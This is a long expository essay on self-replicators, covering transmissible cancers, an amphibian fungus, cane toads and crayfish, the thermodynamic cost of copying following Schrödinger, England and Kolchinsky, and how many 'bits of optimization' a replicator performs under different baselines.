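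Canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer that dogs catch from each other, usually during mating. The cancer cells themselves move to the new dog and divide there, so the new tumour descends from the previous dog's tumour and not from the new dog's own cells. The first of these cells belonged to a dog that lived thousands of years ago. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts the cancer's age at about 11,000 years, while *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, a review of transmissible cancers, puts it at 4,000 to 8,500.

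The evidence for a single lineage is strong. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports that every case has the same piece of mobile DNA inserted in front of a gene called c-myc, and that several other genetic markers also support a single lineage. The same review says the disease occurs in at least 90 countries. This count is rough because, as *The changing global distribution and prevalence of canine transmissible venereal tumour* notes, most countries don't require vets to report cases and many dogs never see a vet.

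The cells are not perfect copies of the original. Small chromosomes have fused, leaving the tumour with only 57 to 59, many fewer than a normal dog cell. The tumour has also taken mitochondria from its hosts. These structures supply a cell with energy and have a small genome of their own. Sequencing of 449 mitochondrial genomes from tumours around the world showed that the lineage had captured new mitochondria from dogs at least five times. This may have kept it going, since a lineage that reproduces without sex tends to accumulate harmful mutations. So the feedstock supplies some of the copies' genetic pattern as well as their raw material.

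A tumour cell responds to molecules that reach it from the surrounding tissue, but it cannot look for another dog. The tumour spreads because dogs find each other, and its five groups of captured mitochondria follow the routes by which dogs moved around the world over the past two thousand years.

In most dogs the immune system appears to limit the tumour. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reports that in experiments only about 13% of the cells survive the transfer and form a visible tumour. The tumour then grows for one to three months with little cell death. After that it stops growing, shrinks, or does both in turn. It rarely kills a dog unless the dog is a puppy or has a weak immune system.

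### A fungus that infects a thousand species

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, is a microscopic fungus that causes the skin disease chytridiomycosis in amphibians. *Prevalence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Amphibians in Northwestern Italy’s Protected Areas* describes the fungus's two life stages, a swimming spore with a single tail and a stationary stage that produces more spores. Researchers have found the fungus in over 1,000 species on several continents.

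A spore needs water to swim in and a host close enough to reach. In laboratory tests, spores swim towards substances such as sugars and proteins, so they can steer over very short distances. Infection can pass through water between animals that never touch. The fungus relies on moving water, infected animals and people to carry it farther.

*Application of Disinfectants for Environmental Control of a Lethal Amphibian Pathogen* attributes declines in at least 501 species to the two fungi that cause the disease. The count comes from a 2019 survey by Ben Scheele and colleagues, who combined published records with the judgement of amphibian specialists. Critics replied in *Science* the next year that the data and methods were deficient, and that it was still unclear which species the disease had affected and how many. Scheele's team stood by the figure. The toll is hard to establish partly because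 many frog populations had already crashed before anyone identified the fungus in the late 1990s, so researchers had to infer the cause afterwards. The critics did not deny that the disease kills amphibians, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the toll.

The fungus's copies are harder to describe than the crayfish's. In *Rapid Global Expansion of the Fungal Disease Chytridiomycosis*, James, Litvintseva and colleagues (2009) found very little DNA sequence variation among strains from around the world and argued that the epidemic came from a recent outbreak of a mostly clonal fungus. But the strains combined the few variants in many different ways. Geneticists have since divided the fungus into several lineages, so frogs in Panama and Korea may carry different ones.

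James and colleagues collected the fungus from healthy amphibian populations as well as declining ones, which suggests that differences between hosts, strains or places sometimes limit the damage. People have done little to stop the spread. Strong disinfectants can kill the fungus but may harm other life in a pond, and researchers are still looking for milder ones.

### Toads that became faster

In 1935, people released cane toads in north-eastern Queensland to control insect pests. The toads failed to do so but spread across tropical Australia. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* puts their advance at 1 to 15 km per year in the first decades and 55 to 60 km per year more recently. In the Fisher–Skellam model, the speed stays constant as long as r and D do, so under this model at least one of them must have changed.

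Radio tracking shows that toads in long-established populations move less than 10 metres on an average night, while those at the front move more than 200. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that the first toads to reach a new area had longer legs than those that followed. The difference in movement is at least partly hereditary, since offspring raised under the same conditions still differed in how fast they dispersed and how straight their paths were. *The accelerating anuran* used high-speed video to compare the toads' hops, and also found differences between front and long-established populations in animals raised in captivity.

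Part of the explanation is that the toads that travel farthest in each generation end up at the front, where they can only breed with other toads that have travelled just as far. Their offspring inherit the traits of both parents, and the fastest of them form the next front. This happens without any toad having to aim for the west coast. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* calls the process spatial sorting and describes it as a spatial analogue of natural selection.

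The speed of the front depends heavily on how straight the toads' paths are. A toad that moved 200 metres every night in a random direction would typically end the year only 3.8 km from where it started. With r = 1, a population of such toads would advance at 3.8 km per year. To reach 55 km per year, it would need a growth rate of about 200, which is impossible for any toad. The same toad would cover 73 km in a year if it kept to a straight line. Front toads must therefore hold a heading for long periods, unless they travel much farther than 200 metres a night or people carry them. They still don't need to know which direction leads out of the occupied area. A toad that goes straight in the wrong direction ends up among the toads behind the front.

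Cane toads copy themselves the least exactly of the replicators in this group. They reproduce sexually, so each toad has its own mixture of genes, and the pattern being copied has changed during the invasion. They are also the hardest to describe as blind, because a toad has eyes and a brain and may well remember the ground it lives on, which would be a small world model. But its memory could cover at most the places it has visited, and the advance across Australia has lasted many toad lifetimes.

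So far nothing has completely stopped the toads' advance. The sea limits where they can spread, and very dry country should slow them down because they lose water through their skin. Conservationists in Western Australia hope to use this by closing off artificial water supplies in a dry coastal strip.

### Order in the copies and order in the ecosystem

Each of these invasions spreads a recognisable pattern over new ground, but their effects on the other species there are much less uniform.

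The frog fungus often makes ecosystems simpler by wiping out species. But it can also live in a population that stays healthy, so you can't predict from its arrival alone what the amphibian community will look like ten years later.

On Madagascar, the number of crayfish species has gone up in some places, at least for now. Andriantsoa and colleagues found marbled crayfish living alongside two of the island's seven native crayfish species, with no sign of disease at either site for at least two years. They tested 100 marbled crayfish for crayfish plague, which has destroyed large populations in Europe. Ninety-six had undetectable or very low levels of the plague organism's DNA, and the team could not confirm the traces in the other four. If marbled crayfish displace the native species, the number of species in those waters will fall back to what it was before, or lower. Van Mierlo and colleagues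 think that marbled crayfish can compete with native species and damage habitats, based on diet studies, competition experiments and their habit of burrowing.

In other cases the ecosystem may change without becoming clearly simpler or more varied. The five sites that Andriantsoa and colleagues studied had no *Biomphalaria pfeifferi*, a freshwater snail that carries the parasite causing schistosomiasis. The researchers suspected that the crayfish had eaten the snails, so they put 28 snails in boxes with crayfish. By morning only shells were left. This shows that the crayfish can eat the snails, but the snails had nowhere to hide in the boxes, and nobody had counted the snails at those sites before the crayfish arrived. If the researchers are right, crayfish have replaced the snails in the lakes, and people nearby may be less likely to catch the parasite. The dog tumour changes its surroundings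 even less. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* reports that it has very little effect on the number of dogs or on how they reproduce.

This matters for the idea of a target region because the state of a lake includes the number, position and condition of everything in it. When marbled crayfish move in, they narrow the range of possible genomes among the lake's crayfish but leave most of the rest of its state open. Even their own numbers vary widely. Two people could catch 154 in an hour in the Ihosy river and fewer than 20 in a river in the rainforest. The Ihosy animals were also significantly larger than those at the other four sites, for reasons nobody has established.

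The copies also make up very little of the matter in the places they invade. A population of 100 million marbled crayfish on Madagascar, each at the median market weight, would weigh 480 tonnes, or less than 5 kg per square kilometre of their range. Grey goo would turn about a quarter of the living world's mass into copies, whereas crayfish leave nearly all the matter around them as something else. The claim that they steer Madagascar's lakes into a small target region is therefore plausible only for the part of the lakes that is crayfish.

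### Boom and collapse

The logistic equation assumes that the food supply keeps renewing itself. If a population eats its food faster than the food grows back, the carrying capacity K falls and the population can crash.

In 1944 the United States Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. The biologist David Klein counted 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963, so the herd had doubled about every two and a half years. When he returned in 1966, he found 42. The reindeer had stripped the island of lichen, their main winter food, and most of them starved during a severe winter. Lichen grows back very slowly, so the herd had destroyed much of the island's capacity to feed reindeer. The 1963 count was therefore a very poor guide to the herd's end state.

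Clonal populations can crash too. Canadian waterweed spreads in Britain almost entirely from broken pieces of the plant. It choked canals and rivers there in the mid-nineteenth century, then declined in many of them. Botanists have proposed several explanations, including the exhaustion of some nutrient, but have not settled on one.

The dog tumour grows and then regresses in each host, usually after three to nine months according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. The lineage survives because some of its cells reach another dog first. Since the old host usually recovers, the tumour does not wipe out the dog population.

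A more lethal replicator can cause its host population to collapse instead. *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, a close relative of the frog fungus, probably reached Europe from East Asia through the pet trade. *Expanding Distribution of Lethal Amphibian Fungus Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in Europe* reports that one salamander population in the Netherlands fell by 99.9% within seven years of the fungus's supposed arrival. A fungus that depended on that one population would have destroyed nearly all its feedstock. Having many host species reduces this risk because the fungus can persist in animals that tolerate it while killing more vulnerable ones nearby.

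## Where does the order in the copies come from?

By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Bacteria that fill a dish don't break this law, because their heat and waste add more entropy than they remove from the broth as they copy themselves.

In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained to a general audience how organisms maintain their order. An adult's body contains about as much matter and energy after a year of meals as before, and any atom of nitrogen is as good as another, so he asked what eating achieves. He answered that everything an organism does produces entropy, which pushes it towards death, and that it stays alive by getting rid of this entropy. Animals take in highly ordered organic compounds and return them in a degraded form, while plants depend mainly on sunlight. Schrödinger described this as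 feeding on "negative entropy".

Other physicists objected, and in a later note Schrödinger conceded that if he had been writing only for physicists, he would have discussed free energy instead, which at a fixed temperature is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Francis Simon had pointed out to him that the argument about order didn't explain why people can't live on charcoal or diamond pulp. A lump of coal and the oxygen needed to burn it are very well ordered in the physicist's sense. Burning them produces a great deal of entropy, but nearly all of it leaves as heat, and the carbon dioxide that remains has roughly the same entropy as the coal and oxygen had. Schrödinger concluded that giving off heat is essential to life because organisms dispose of their surplus entropy that way.

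Growing cells usually get rid of entropy by releasing heat, but they can also do it through their waste. *Endothermic microbial growth* (Von Stockar, Marison and Liu, 2000) reported the first experiments showing that some microbes absorb heat as they grow. This is possible if their waste, such as a gas, has much more entropy than their food. *Charting dissipation across the microbial world* (2025) notes that in certain types of metabolism, waste might even carry away more entropy than heat does.

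### England's minimum price for a copy

Schrödinger's account explains why copying is possible but not how much entropy it has to produce. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum by comparing the chance that a replicator makes a copy with the chance that the process runs backwards.

He considers a sealed flask that can exchange heat with surroundings at temperature T. Suppose the flask's atoms go from one exact arrangement, i, to another, j, and release heat Q. Then

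P(i → j) / P(j → i) = e^(Q/kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions, so at equilibrium every step happens as often as its reversal. Arrangement j has less energy than i and is therefore more common at equilibrium, by a factor of e^(Q/kT). For the traffic to balance, a step from i to j must be more likely than a step back by the same factor. A step that releases 10kT of heat, for example, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. The relation also holds for individual steps in a flask that is far from equilibrium.

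Next, the exact arrangements have to be sorted into groups. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, an earlier version of the paper, imagined showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement and asking how many live, healthy *E. coli* it contained. Group I is then every arrangement with one bacterium at the start of its growth cycle, and group II every arrangement with two. Averaging over all the routes from I to II gives

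Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)].

Q is now the average heat released, and ΔS is the change in the entropy of everything in the flask, including food and waste, in units of k. Together they are the total entropy produced. P(I → II) is the chance that one bacterium becomes two in a given time. P(II → I) is the chance that, after the same time again, the flask is back to one bacterium and the food the other was made from. The less likely this reversal is, the more entropy the copying must produce.

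In a growing population, let each replicator make a copy at rate g and let each new copy turn back into its ingredients at rate δ. Over a very short time dt, the two chances are g dt and δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves England's bound:

Q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ).

Here Q and Δs refer to the making of one copy. A population can grow only if g is larger than δ, which makes the right-hand side positive, so growth always produces entropy. The bound also implies that a fragile replicator can produce less entropy per copy than a durable one, since a larger δ makes the logarithm smaller.

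### RNA and a bacterium

England first applied the bound to an RNA molecule that copies itself by forming a single new bond and doubles its population in an hour. He assumed that the copying reaction runs backwards more slowly than water breaks such a bond, which has a half-life of about four years. That is about 35,000 times the doubling time, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. He gives the minimum heat as 7 kilocalories per mole, though multiplying 10.5 by the thermal energy per mole at room temperature gives closer to 6. Experiments suggest that the reaction releases about 10 kilocalories per mole, so the molecule appears to work close to the limit.

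DNA lasts much longer, with a half-life of around 30 million years in the same calculation. This raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction releases, so a DNA molecule could not copy itself in this way every hour. Cells copy DNA at about 1,000 base pairs per second, but they use enzymes clamped to the strand. England replied that the enzymes would speed up the reverse reaction too, so the groups of arrangements in the calculation have to include them.

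For *E. coli*, the reversal is too unlikely for anyone to observe. Two growing cells would normally become four in the next 20 minutes. England argued that the most likely way back to one new cell is for one of the two to disintegrate while the other divides slightly early and one of its daughters also disintegrates. He assumed that a cell is less likely to turn back into food than to have all its peptide bonds, the links between the amino acids in its proteins, break at once. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each with a half-life of around 600 years. The logarithm of the probability is about −21 per bond for one disintegration, or −42 for both.

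The total entropy produced must therefore be at least 42k per bond. The measured heat alone contributes 220k, a little over five times as much. His estimates also show where the entropy goes:

| Change for each amino acid added to a protein | Entropy change, in units of k |
|---|---|
| The amino acid moves from the broth to a fixed place in the protein | about −12 |
| One oxygen molecule becomes carbon dioxide | about +6 |
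| Heat passes into the surroundings | about +220 |

England generously allowed for entropy inside the flask to fall by up to 10k per bond, but the heat still adds 22 times as much entropy outside. One division releases about 1.5 billionths of a joule, so filling the dish with 20 to 100 billion cells would release 30 to 150 joules. That would warm the broth by less than two degrees even if no heat escaped. The heat released comes to about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry cells, a twentieth of what Freitas assumed for grey goo.

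### What the bound leaves open

A minimum entropy production doesn't explain why anything replicates. A bomb produces plenty of entropy without copying anything, and England's general inequality also applies to computers and molecular motors. Nor does the minimum determine how fast a replicator grows, because thermodynamics limits only the ratio of the replication rate g to the decay rate δ. By this bound alone, *E. coli* might grow much faster while producing the same heat. England expected slow steps in the cell's chemistry, such as building proteins accurately, to limit its growth far more than the bound does.

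Kolchinsky (2024) made a more basic criticism in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, arguing that g and δ cannot be the birth and death rates of any real population. If a molecule X that copies itself from an ingredient A can also fall apart into A on its own, then A can turn into X on its own, because every chemical reaction can run in both directions. Spontaneous formation and copying both turn A into X, so the ratio of forward to reverse rates is the same for both. If X decays mostly on its own, new X must therefore also form mostly on its own, and X is hardly a replicator. If X instead decays by the copying reaction in reverse, two X molecules have to meet. The decay rate then rises with the square of the population, so there is no constant δ for each molecule.

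Real replicators avoid the contradiction by decaying into something other than their ingredients. But then decay and copying are separate processes, and the decay rate puts no useful limit on the entropy that copying must produce. Kolchinsky applied this to both of England's examples. Copying the RNA releases the small molecule pyrophosphate, and when pyrophosphate is plentiful, the reverse reaction can remove a nucleotide in about a minute, far faster than the four-year breakdown that England had assumed was the quicker process. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 × 10^-4 per generation. Using that rate as δ, the bound requires each division to produce at least 7.6k of entropy. The actual figure is about 3.3 × 10^11 k, and splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, produces about 20k.

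This criticism doesn't undermine the general inequality, which Kolchinsky derives himself before applying it. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) also derives England's relation from deterministic laws of motion instead of random ones. The minimum of 42k per bond is less secure. It doesn't depend on a measured death rate, but it assumes that turning back into food is less likely than losing every peptide bond at once. Kolchinsky warns against trusting intuition about events this improbable.

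None of this changes the table's entries, which come from measured heat and estimates of how much room the molecules have. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some people think England's generalised second law is unnecessary, because physicists can already add up the entropy that an open system produces and exchanges. This simpler accounting is enough to explain how copies can be orderly without breaking the second law.

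### A fungus in a sealed box

The accounting is a problem for Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which requires a target region smaller than the basin of attraction. A commenter on his essay *The ground of optimization* imagined a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores in which a mushroom grows. Total entropy rises as it grows, so there are more ways to arrange the atoms into the final contents than into the original soil, air and spores. The box has moved into a larger region, so it seems that nothing in a closed box, including the fungus, can be an optimizing system.

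The laws of motion are reversible, which makes this objection stronger. Two different exact arrangements of an isolated box can never lead to the same later one, so a trillion possible starting arrangements lead to a trillion different final ones. The rule that made ten coins match the first one turned 512 different arrangements into the same one, which no isolated machine could do. A real coin-turner would have to leave traces of the old arrangement somewhere else, usually as heat.

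Flint's own example of a tree in a sealed region has the same problem. He compares the tree with all possible arrangements of the same atoms, most of which are a uniform haze. The tree is extremely rare by that standard, but so were the seed and fertile soil it grew from.

Flint had considered a related worry, that any sealed system eventually runs down into a uniform mixture. One of the two repairs he suggested is to require only that the system tends towards its target up to some time T. For the fungus, T could be a month, before it runs out of food and decays. England similarly calls the growth of bacteria in a sealed flask a "mere transient" on the way to equilibrium. But the entropy of the box starts rising on the first day, so the time limit addresses the complaint that the order doesn't last, but not the commenter's complaint that the region never got smaller.

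The other repair is to assume an external power source. The fungus gets its energy from the soil, so this repair means taking the food out of the box and supplying it through a pipe. A second commenter added that the system needs somewhere to send its entropy. Without an outlet, the box would get hotter and fill with waste. With food coming in and heat and waste going out, the entropy inside can fall while the total still rises. This answers the objection, but the system is no longer closed, as Flint's definition required, and the verdict now depends on where somebody draws the boundary.

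The change in entropy depends on the boundary. Inside a box that keeps matter in but lets heat out, entropy may rise or fall, depending on what the fungus eats and excretes. England notes that a bacterium turning its food into gas might raise the entropy inside its flask even as it builds a new cell. Producing a little more gas should not determine whether a fungus is steering the soil.

Even in an isolated box, the fungus can reach a smaller region of possible states if the description leaves out most of the atoms' details. For example, if we record only whether each cubic centimetre of soil contains fungus, and the fungus spreads everywhere, then many different starting positions of the spores lead to the same final record. There are still as many exact arrangements as before, but their differences are now in the heat and waste, which the record ignores. The description of a ball rolling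 to the bottom of a valley must also leave out such details, because the ball's energy ends up as heat in the ground.

Choosing variables this way has a drawback, which another commenter illustrated with a metal bar. The temperature of an insulated bar evens out whatever pattern of hot and cold spots it starts with. If you record only the temperature at each point, many starting patterns lead to the same uniform result, even though all that has happened is an ordinary rise in entropy.

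Whether a process has a low-entropy output depends on which variables are measured and where the boundary is drawn. In England's estimates for *E. coli*, entropy per amino acid falls by 12k if only the amino acid's position is counted, falls by at most 10k for the whole flask, and rises by at least 210k once the surroundings are included. Once the variables and the boundary are chosen, the entropy change can be measured. Wentworth's conjecture sets the boundary at the part of the world that a system steers, but it does not specify the variables.

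### Why a crystal is different

Crystals also repeat one pattern many times. As water freezes, its molecules join a regular lattice and their entropy falls. Schrödinger calculates the entropy change of melting as the heat absorbed divided by the absolute temperature. For ice, this is about 2.6k per molecule, and freezing removes the same amount. Below 0°C, the heat released by freezing adds slightly more entropy to the surroundings than the water loses.

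Freezing the 20 millilitres of broth would lower its entropy by about 1.8 × 10^24 k, if it behaved like pure water. Filling it with 100 billion bacteria would lower it by at most 1.6 × 10^21 k, using England's generous allowance. By this measure, freezing creates roughly a thousand times as much order as the bacteria do. The bomb was ruled out because rubble has high entropy, but that argument doesn't rule out ice, which has lower entropy than the broth.

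Ice is the stable state of water below 0°C, so it lasts as long as the cold does. Bacteria, however, stay orderly only while they have a supply of free energy, and those in England's sealed flask will eventually starve and fall apart.

Water molecules form ice because of their shape and the forces between them. A seed crystal can start the process sooner, but water that is cold enough will freeze without one. Some substances have several crystal forms, and a seed can determine which one grows, but only from the small number that the molecules allow. Broth does not determine the genomes of microbes in this way. Sterile broth stays sterile, and the same broth can feed many different species.

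In a later chapter of *What is Life?*, Schrödinger described life as existing order that can maintain itself and produce orderly events. He attributed this ability to chromosomes, which he called aperiodic solids because each group of atoms in them has its own role instead of repeating its neighbour's. Food supplies the free energy for a new bacterium, but the parent's genome determines what kind of bacterium it will be.

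## How many bits of optimization does a replicator perform?

Bits of optimization measure how improbable an outcome is under a stated baseline. Each bit halves the probability, so an outcome with a one-in-eight chance represents three bits. For a replicator, two reasonable baselines give answers that differ by a factor equal to the number of copies. In Freitas's grey goo calculation, that factor is about 7 × 10^32.

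### Counting improbability

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization in bits for a process that ranks outcomes from best to worst. You count the outcomes at least as good as the one the process achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, because two in eight are at least that good. A one-in-a-trillion outcome is worth about 40 bits.

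Probabilities can replace the counts when some outcomes are likelier than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, writes the result as

bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x | default).

The default is the probability distribution for a world in which nobody acts or somebody takes a default action. Yudkowsky's post begins by counting possible states, but a summary quoted in a later rerun of the post uses the improbability of success without the process. These two measures give very different results for a replicator.

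Bits add up across independent outcomes. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight positions performs three bits of optimization on one puzzle and 300 on a hundred. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found it odd that running such a machine more often would make it more powerful. Yudkowsky had noted that programmers had to build the chess computer Deep Blue only once, although it had to work out each game separately. Similarly, one could count a replicator once or once per copy.

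The measure also ignores difficulty. A commenter named Toby compared two tasks that both require ten million bits of output. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, and in the other, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Only two strings satisfy the first requirement, so it is worth 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings satisfy the second, so it is worth fewer bits even though it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it, whereas somebody trying strings at random would find it harder than the second. Copying also takes only a short program and has a very narrow result, so a high score doesn't show that a complicated process produced the result.

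### Optimization as a shorter description

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* formalizes optimization as lowering the average length of the label that a code gives to the state of the world. The code is the best one for a model M that gives high probabilities to the desired states, so state x gets a label of −log₂ P(x | M) bits. Wentworth's house-builders shorten the label of their world by building the house, because M gives a higher probability to states that contain it.

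Minimizing the expected length of a state's label under a model M is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. When the number of possible states is finite, any utility function u defines a model M in which P(x | M) is proportional to 2^u(x). Each extra unit of utility then shortens the state's label by one bit.

If the world's states actually follow a distribution P, the average label length is the entropy of P plus a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M. For any two distributions P and Q, this divergence is

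D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all states x. It is the average number of bits you waste by using a code designed for Q when the states follow P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If P makes one state certain, D is simply the improbability of that state under Q, in bits.

Wentworth illustrates the divergence with a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Somebody tips the box on its side and shakes it, so the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. Each of these now has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16, so D = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

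Label lengths are less useful for measuring how much optimization has happened. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, an action's advantage in bits equals its advantage in expected utility. Doubling every utility therefore doubles the bits, even though the preferences stay the same. Somebody who values each copy of a replicator at two units would credit grey goo with twice the 7 × 10^32 bits it gets at one unit per copy.

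Success also doesn't have to involve much compression. In a comment on Wentworth's post, localdeity imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who hates a random quarter of its states. Describing one of the states this person likes still takes 99.58 bits. The ten-million-bit task, by contrast, shows that a simple rule can produce a great deal of compression.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to the review, listed six formal requirements for a better measure based on utility, including that rescaling the utility function should make no difference. It proved that only rescaled versions of expected utility satisfy all six. It also described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that drops one requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that achieves a result at least as good, so wasted motion does not count. The Kullback–Leibler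 divergence requires only a default distribution, but Garrabrant's measure also requires a utility function, and there is no obvious one for a bacterium.

### Why distance can only reduce the bits

Wentworth used this divergence to prove that a system cannot apply more bits of optimization to distant things than to its direct outputs. Let M₀ be the system's direct outputs and M₁, M₂ and so on be successive layers of the world between the system and its target. Compare the actual distribution P with a reference distribution Q, in which something else determines M₀ but the rest of the world works the same way. If Dᵢ is the divergence between P and Q at layer i, then Dᵢ₊₁ ≤ Dᵢ.

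The proof calculates the divergence for two neighbouring layers together, in two ways:

D(both layers) = Dᵢ + (average divergence of layer i+1 once layer i is known)

D(both layers) = Dᵢ₊₁ + (average divergence of layer i once layer i+1 is known)

In the first line, the bracket is zero because a given state of layer i has the same effects in both worlds. In the second line, the bracket cannot be negative. So Dᵢ is at least Dᵢ₊₁, which proves the theorem. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Putting two distributions through the same process never makes them easier to tell apart.

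In the marble example, suppose there is an even chance that somebody lays the box flat after the tilting and shakes it until the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 16 slots. The probability of each of the four favoured slots falls from 1/4 to 5/32, and the other twelve each get 1/32. Only about 0.45 of the two bits remain.

A reader told Wentworth that a standard textbook already included the result as a version of the second law of thermodynamics, and gave the example that rooms don't stay tidy. If the reference distribution is uniform at every layer, D is the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so losing bits is the same as gaining entropy.

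The proof assumes that only the system's outputs differ between the two worlds and that influence passes through the layers in order. The same reader pointed out that some arrows in Wentworth's diagram ran from later layers back to earlier ones, so the first bracket might not be zero. Wentworth thought that nested Markov blankets could always be rearranged into a one-way chain. In the bacterial dish, cells can swim back towards the centre, so rings of broth don't work well as layers. Snapshots of the whole dish at successive minutes avoid this problem, because the dish's state at one minute affects its state at the next minute but not at the previous one.

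Whether the number of bits increases as bacteria multiply depends on the reference distribution. Bacteria seem to contradict the theorem because a dish that starts with one orderly cell ends with tens of billions, so order appears to increase with distance and time.

### One seed and N copies

Suppose a world has N sites, each of which can hold b bits. Each site has 2^b possible patterns, and the whole world has 2^(bN) possible arrangements. One site contains a seed with pattern s, which copies itself without errors until every site has that pattern.

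Under the first baseline, all final arrangements are equally likely. Exactly one of the 2^(bN) arrangements has pattern s everywhere, so its probability is 2^(−bN) and reaching it counts as bN bits of optimization.

The second baseline keeps the same feedstock and physical laws and randomizes only the seed's site, so all 2^b patterns are equally likely there. The site contains s with probability 2^(−b), and s then copies itself everywhere as before. The outcome therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−b) and is worth at most b bits. It could be worth less, because some other starting pattern might lead to the same result.

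| Example | Bits per site (b) | Sites (N) | All arrangements equally likely | Only the seed randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of coins copying the first | 1 | 10 | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| *E. coli* genomes in the dish | 9 million | 20 billion | 1.8 × 10^17 bits | at most 9 million bits |
| Grey goo | 70 million | 7 × 10^32 | 4.9 × 10^40 bits | at most 70 million bits |

The second row includes only the cells' DNA, at two bits for each of 4.5 million base pairs, and uses the lower estimate for a full dish. It also leaves out mutations, which make little difference. With one error in about 1,100 genome copies, roughly 97% of the cells still have the founder's exact genome after 36 doublings.

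The grey goo row uses Freitas's estimates of 7 × 10^7 atoms per device and 7 × 10^32 devices, and assumes one bit per atom. Nobody knows the right number of bits, because it depends on how many ways the atoms could be arranged. But a different number would change both counts in proportion, so the first would still be N times the second.

The limit of b bits holds even if copying is imperfect. Suppose seed s leads to some outcome with probability p. Under the second baseline, s occurs with probability 2^(−b), so the outcome has probability at least 2^(−b) × p. Having the actual seed therefore makes any outcome at most 2^b times as likely as it is under the baseline. This remains true if the seed grows eyes and a brain, because the argument doesn't depend on what happens between the seed and the outcome. The limit applies to a human embryo as much as to a bacterium, so it can't be used to distinguish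 replicators from agents.

### What the two counts measure

The coins show how the two counts fit together. The copying rule works for heads and tails alike, so randomizing the first coin gives either ten heads or ten tails. Getting from complete disorder to "all ten coins match" is worth nine bits. Making them all heads is worth one more. In general, when any pattern can copy itself,

bN = b(N − 1) + b.

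The b(N − 1) bits come from the sites all having the same pattern, and copying would produce them for any pattern. The other b bits come from the choice of pattern, which only the seed determines. Measuring against the first baseline counts all the order in the final state, while measuring against the second counts only the part that depended on having this seed instead of a random one.

Copying shortens the description of the sites in the same way. Before the copying, describing N random sites takes bN bits. Afterwards, you can write out the pattern once, state the number of copies and add a short instruction to repeat it. For grey goo, the description shrinks from 4.9 × 10^40 bits to about 70 million, 109 of which state the number of copies.

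The summary of Yudkowsky's post uses a world without the process as the baseline. That world lacks the seed but still has the laws that let it copy itself, so pattern s is much more likely to form once by chance and then copy itself everywhere than to form independently at every site. The outcome is therefore still worth about b bits, or up to 109 fewer for grey goo, since the pattern could form first at any of 7 × 10^32 sites. The larger count, bN, is correct only for a baseline in which nothing copies anything.

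Treating a whole colony as the system doesn't give the larger figure either. Suppose n sites contain the pattern s, and the baseline randomizes each of them separately. If random patterns are inert, one site containing s is enough to refill the world. This happens with probability of about n times 2^(−b), so the colony scores at most about b − log₂ n bits. A colony of a billion cells scores about 30 bits less than a single cell, because losing any one member hardly matters.

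Wentworth's theorem measures the optimizer's choice, not the total order that results. When a reader asked whether the theorem assumes that all the optimization takes place in the optimizer, Wentworth said that it does. He wanted to count what the optimizer does and leave out optimization by anything in its environment. If the optimizer is the first bacterium, its descendants are part of the environment, so the optimization they do isn't counted.

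This affects the agent-like structure conjecture, under which a world model becomes more likely as a system's size or optimizing power grows. If optimizing power is the total order the replicator produces, grey goo has an enormous amount for a device that can be described in nine megabytes, and it would be a strong counterexample provided that it has no world model or planner. If optimizing power is only the selection due to the seed, it cannot exceed the size of the seed's description, and the counterexample is much weaker.

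The larger count also gives the bottle cap a very high score, although a replicator was supposed to score higher. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10^25 molecules. If the water evaporated into a dry room of 50 cubic metres, each molecule would have 100,000 times as much space, which adds about 16.6 bits per molecule. By this count, a cap that keeps the water in its bottle is worth 2.8 × 10^26 bits, over a billion times as much as the genomes in the dish but far less than the grey goo total. The smaller count also gives the cap some bits, because most random arrangements of its atoms would not seal a bottle. So bits alone don't explain why a replicator seems to steer and a cap doesn't.

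### Choosing among seeds

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 bacterial strains in a freezer and a technician chooses one to put in a dish. If nothing else varies, each strain leads to one final state, so the choice is among at most 1,024 outcomes and provides at most ten bits of optimization. In general, choosing among R viable seeds provides at most log₂ R bits. If chance affects growth, each seed leads to a distribution of outcomes, but there are still at most R distributions to choose from. This limit doesn't depend on how many copies the replicator makes. If no strain in the freezer stops at exactly five billion cells, the technician can't get that result by using a larger dish.

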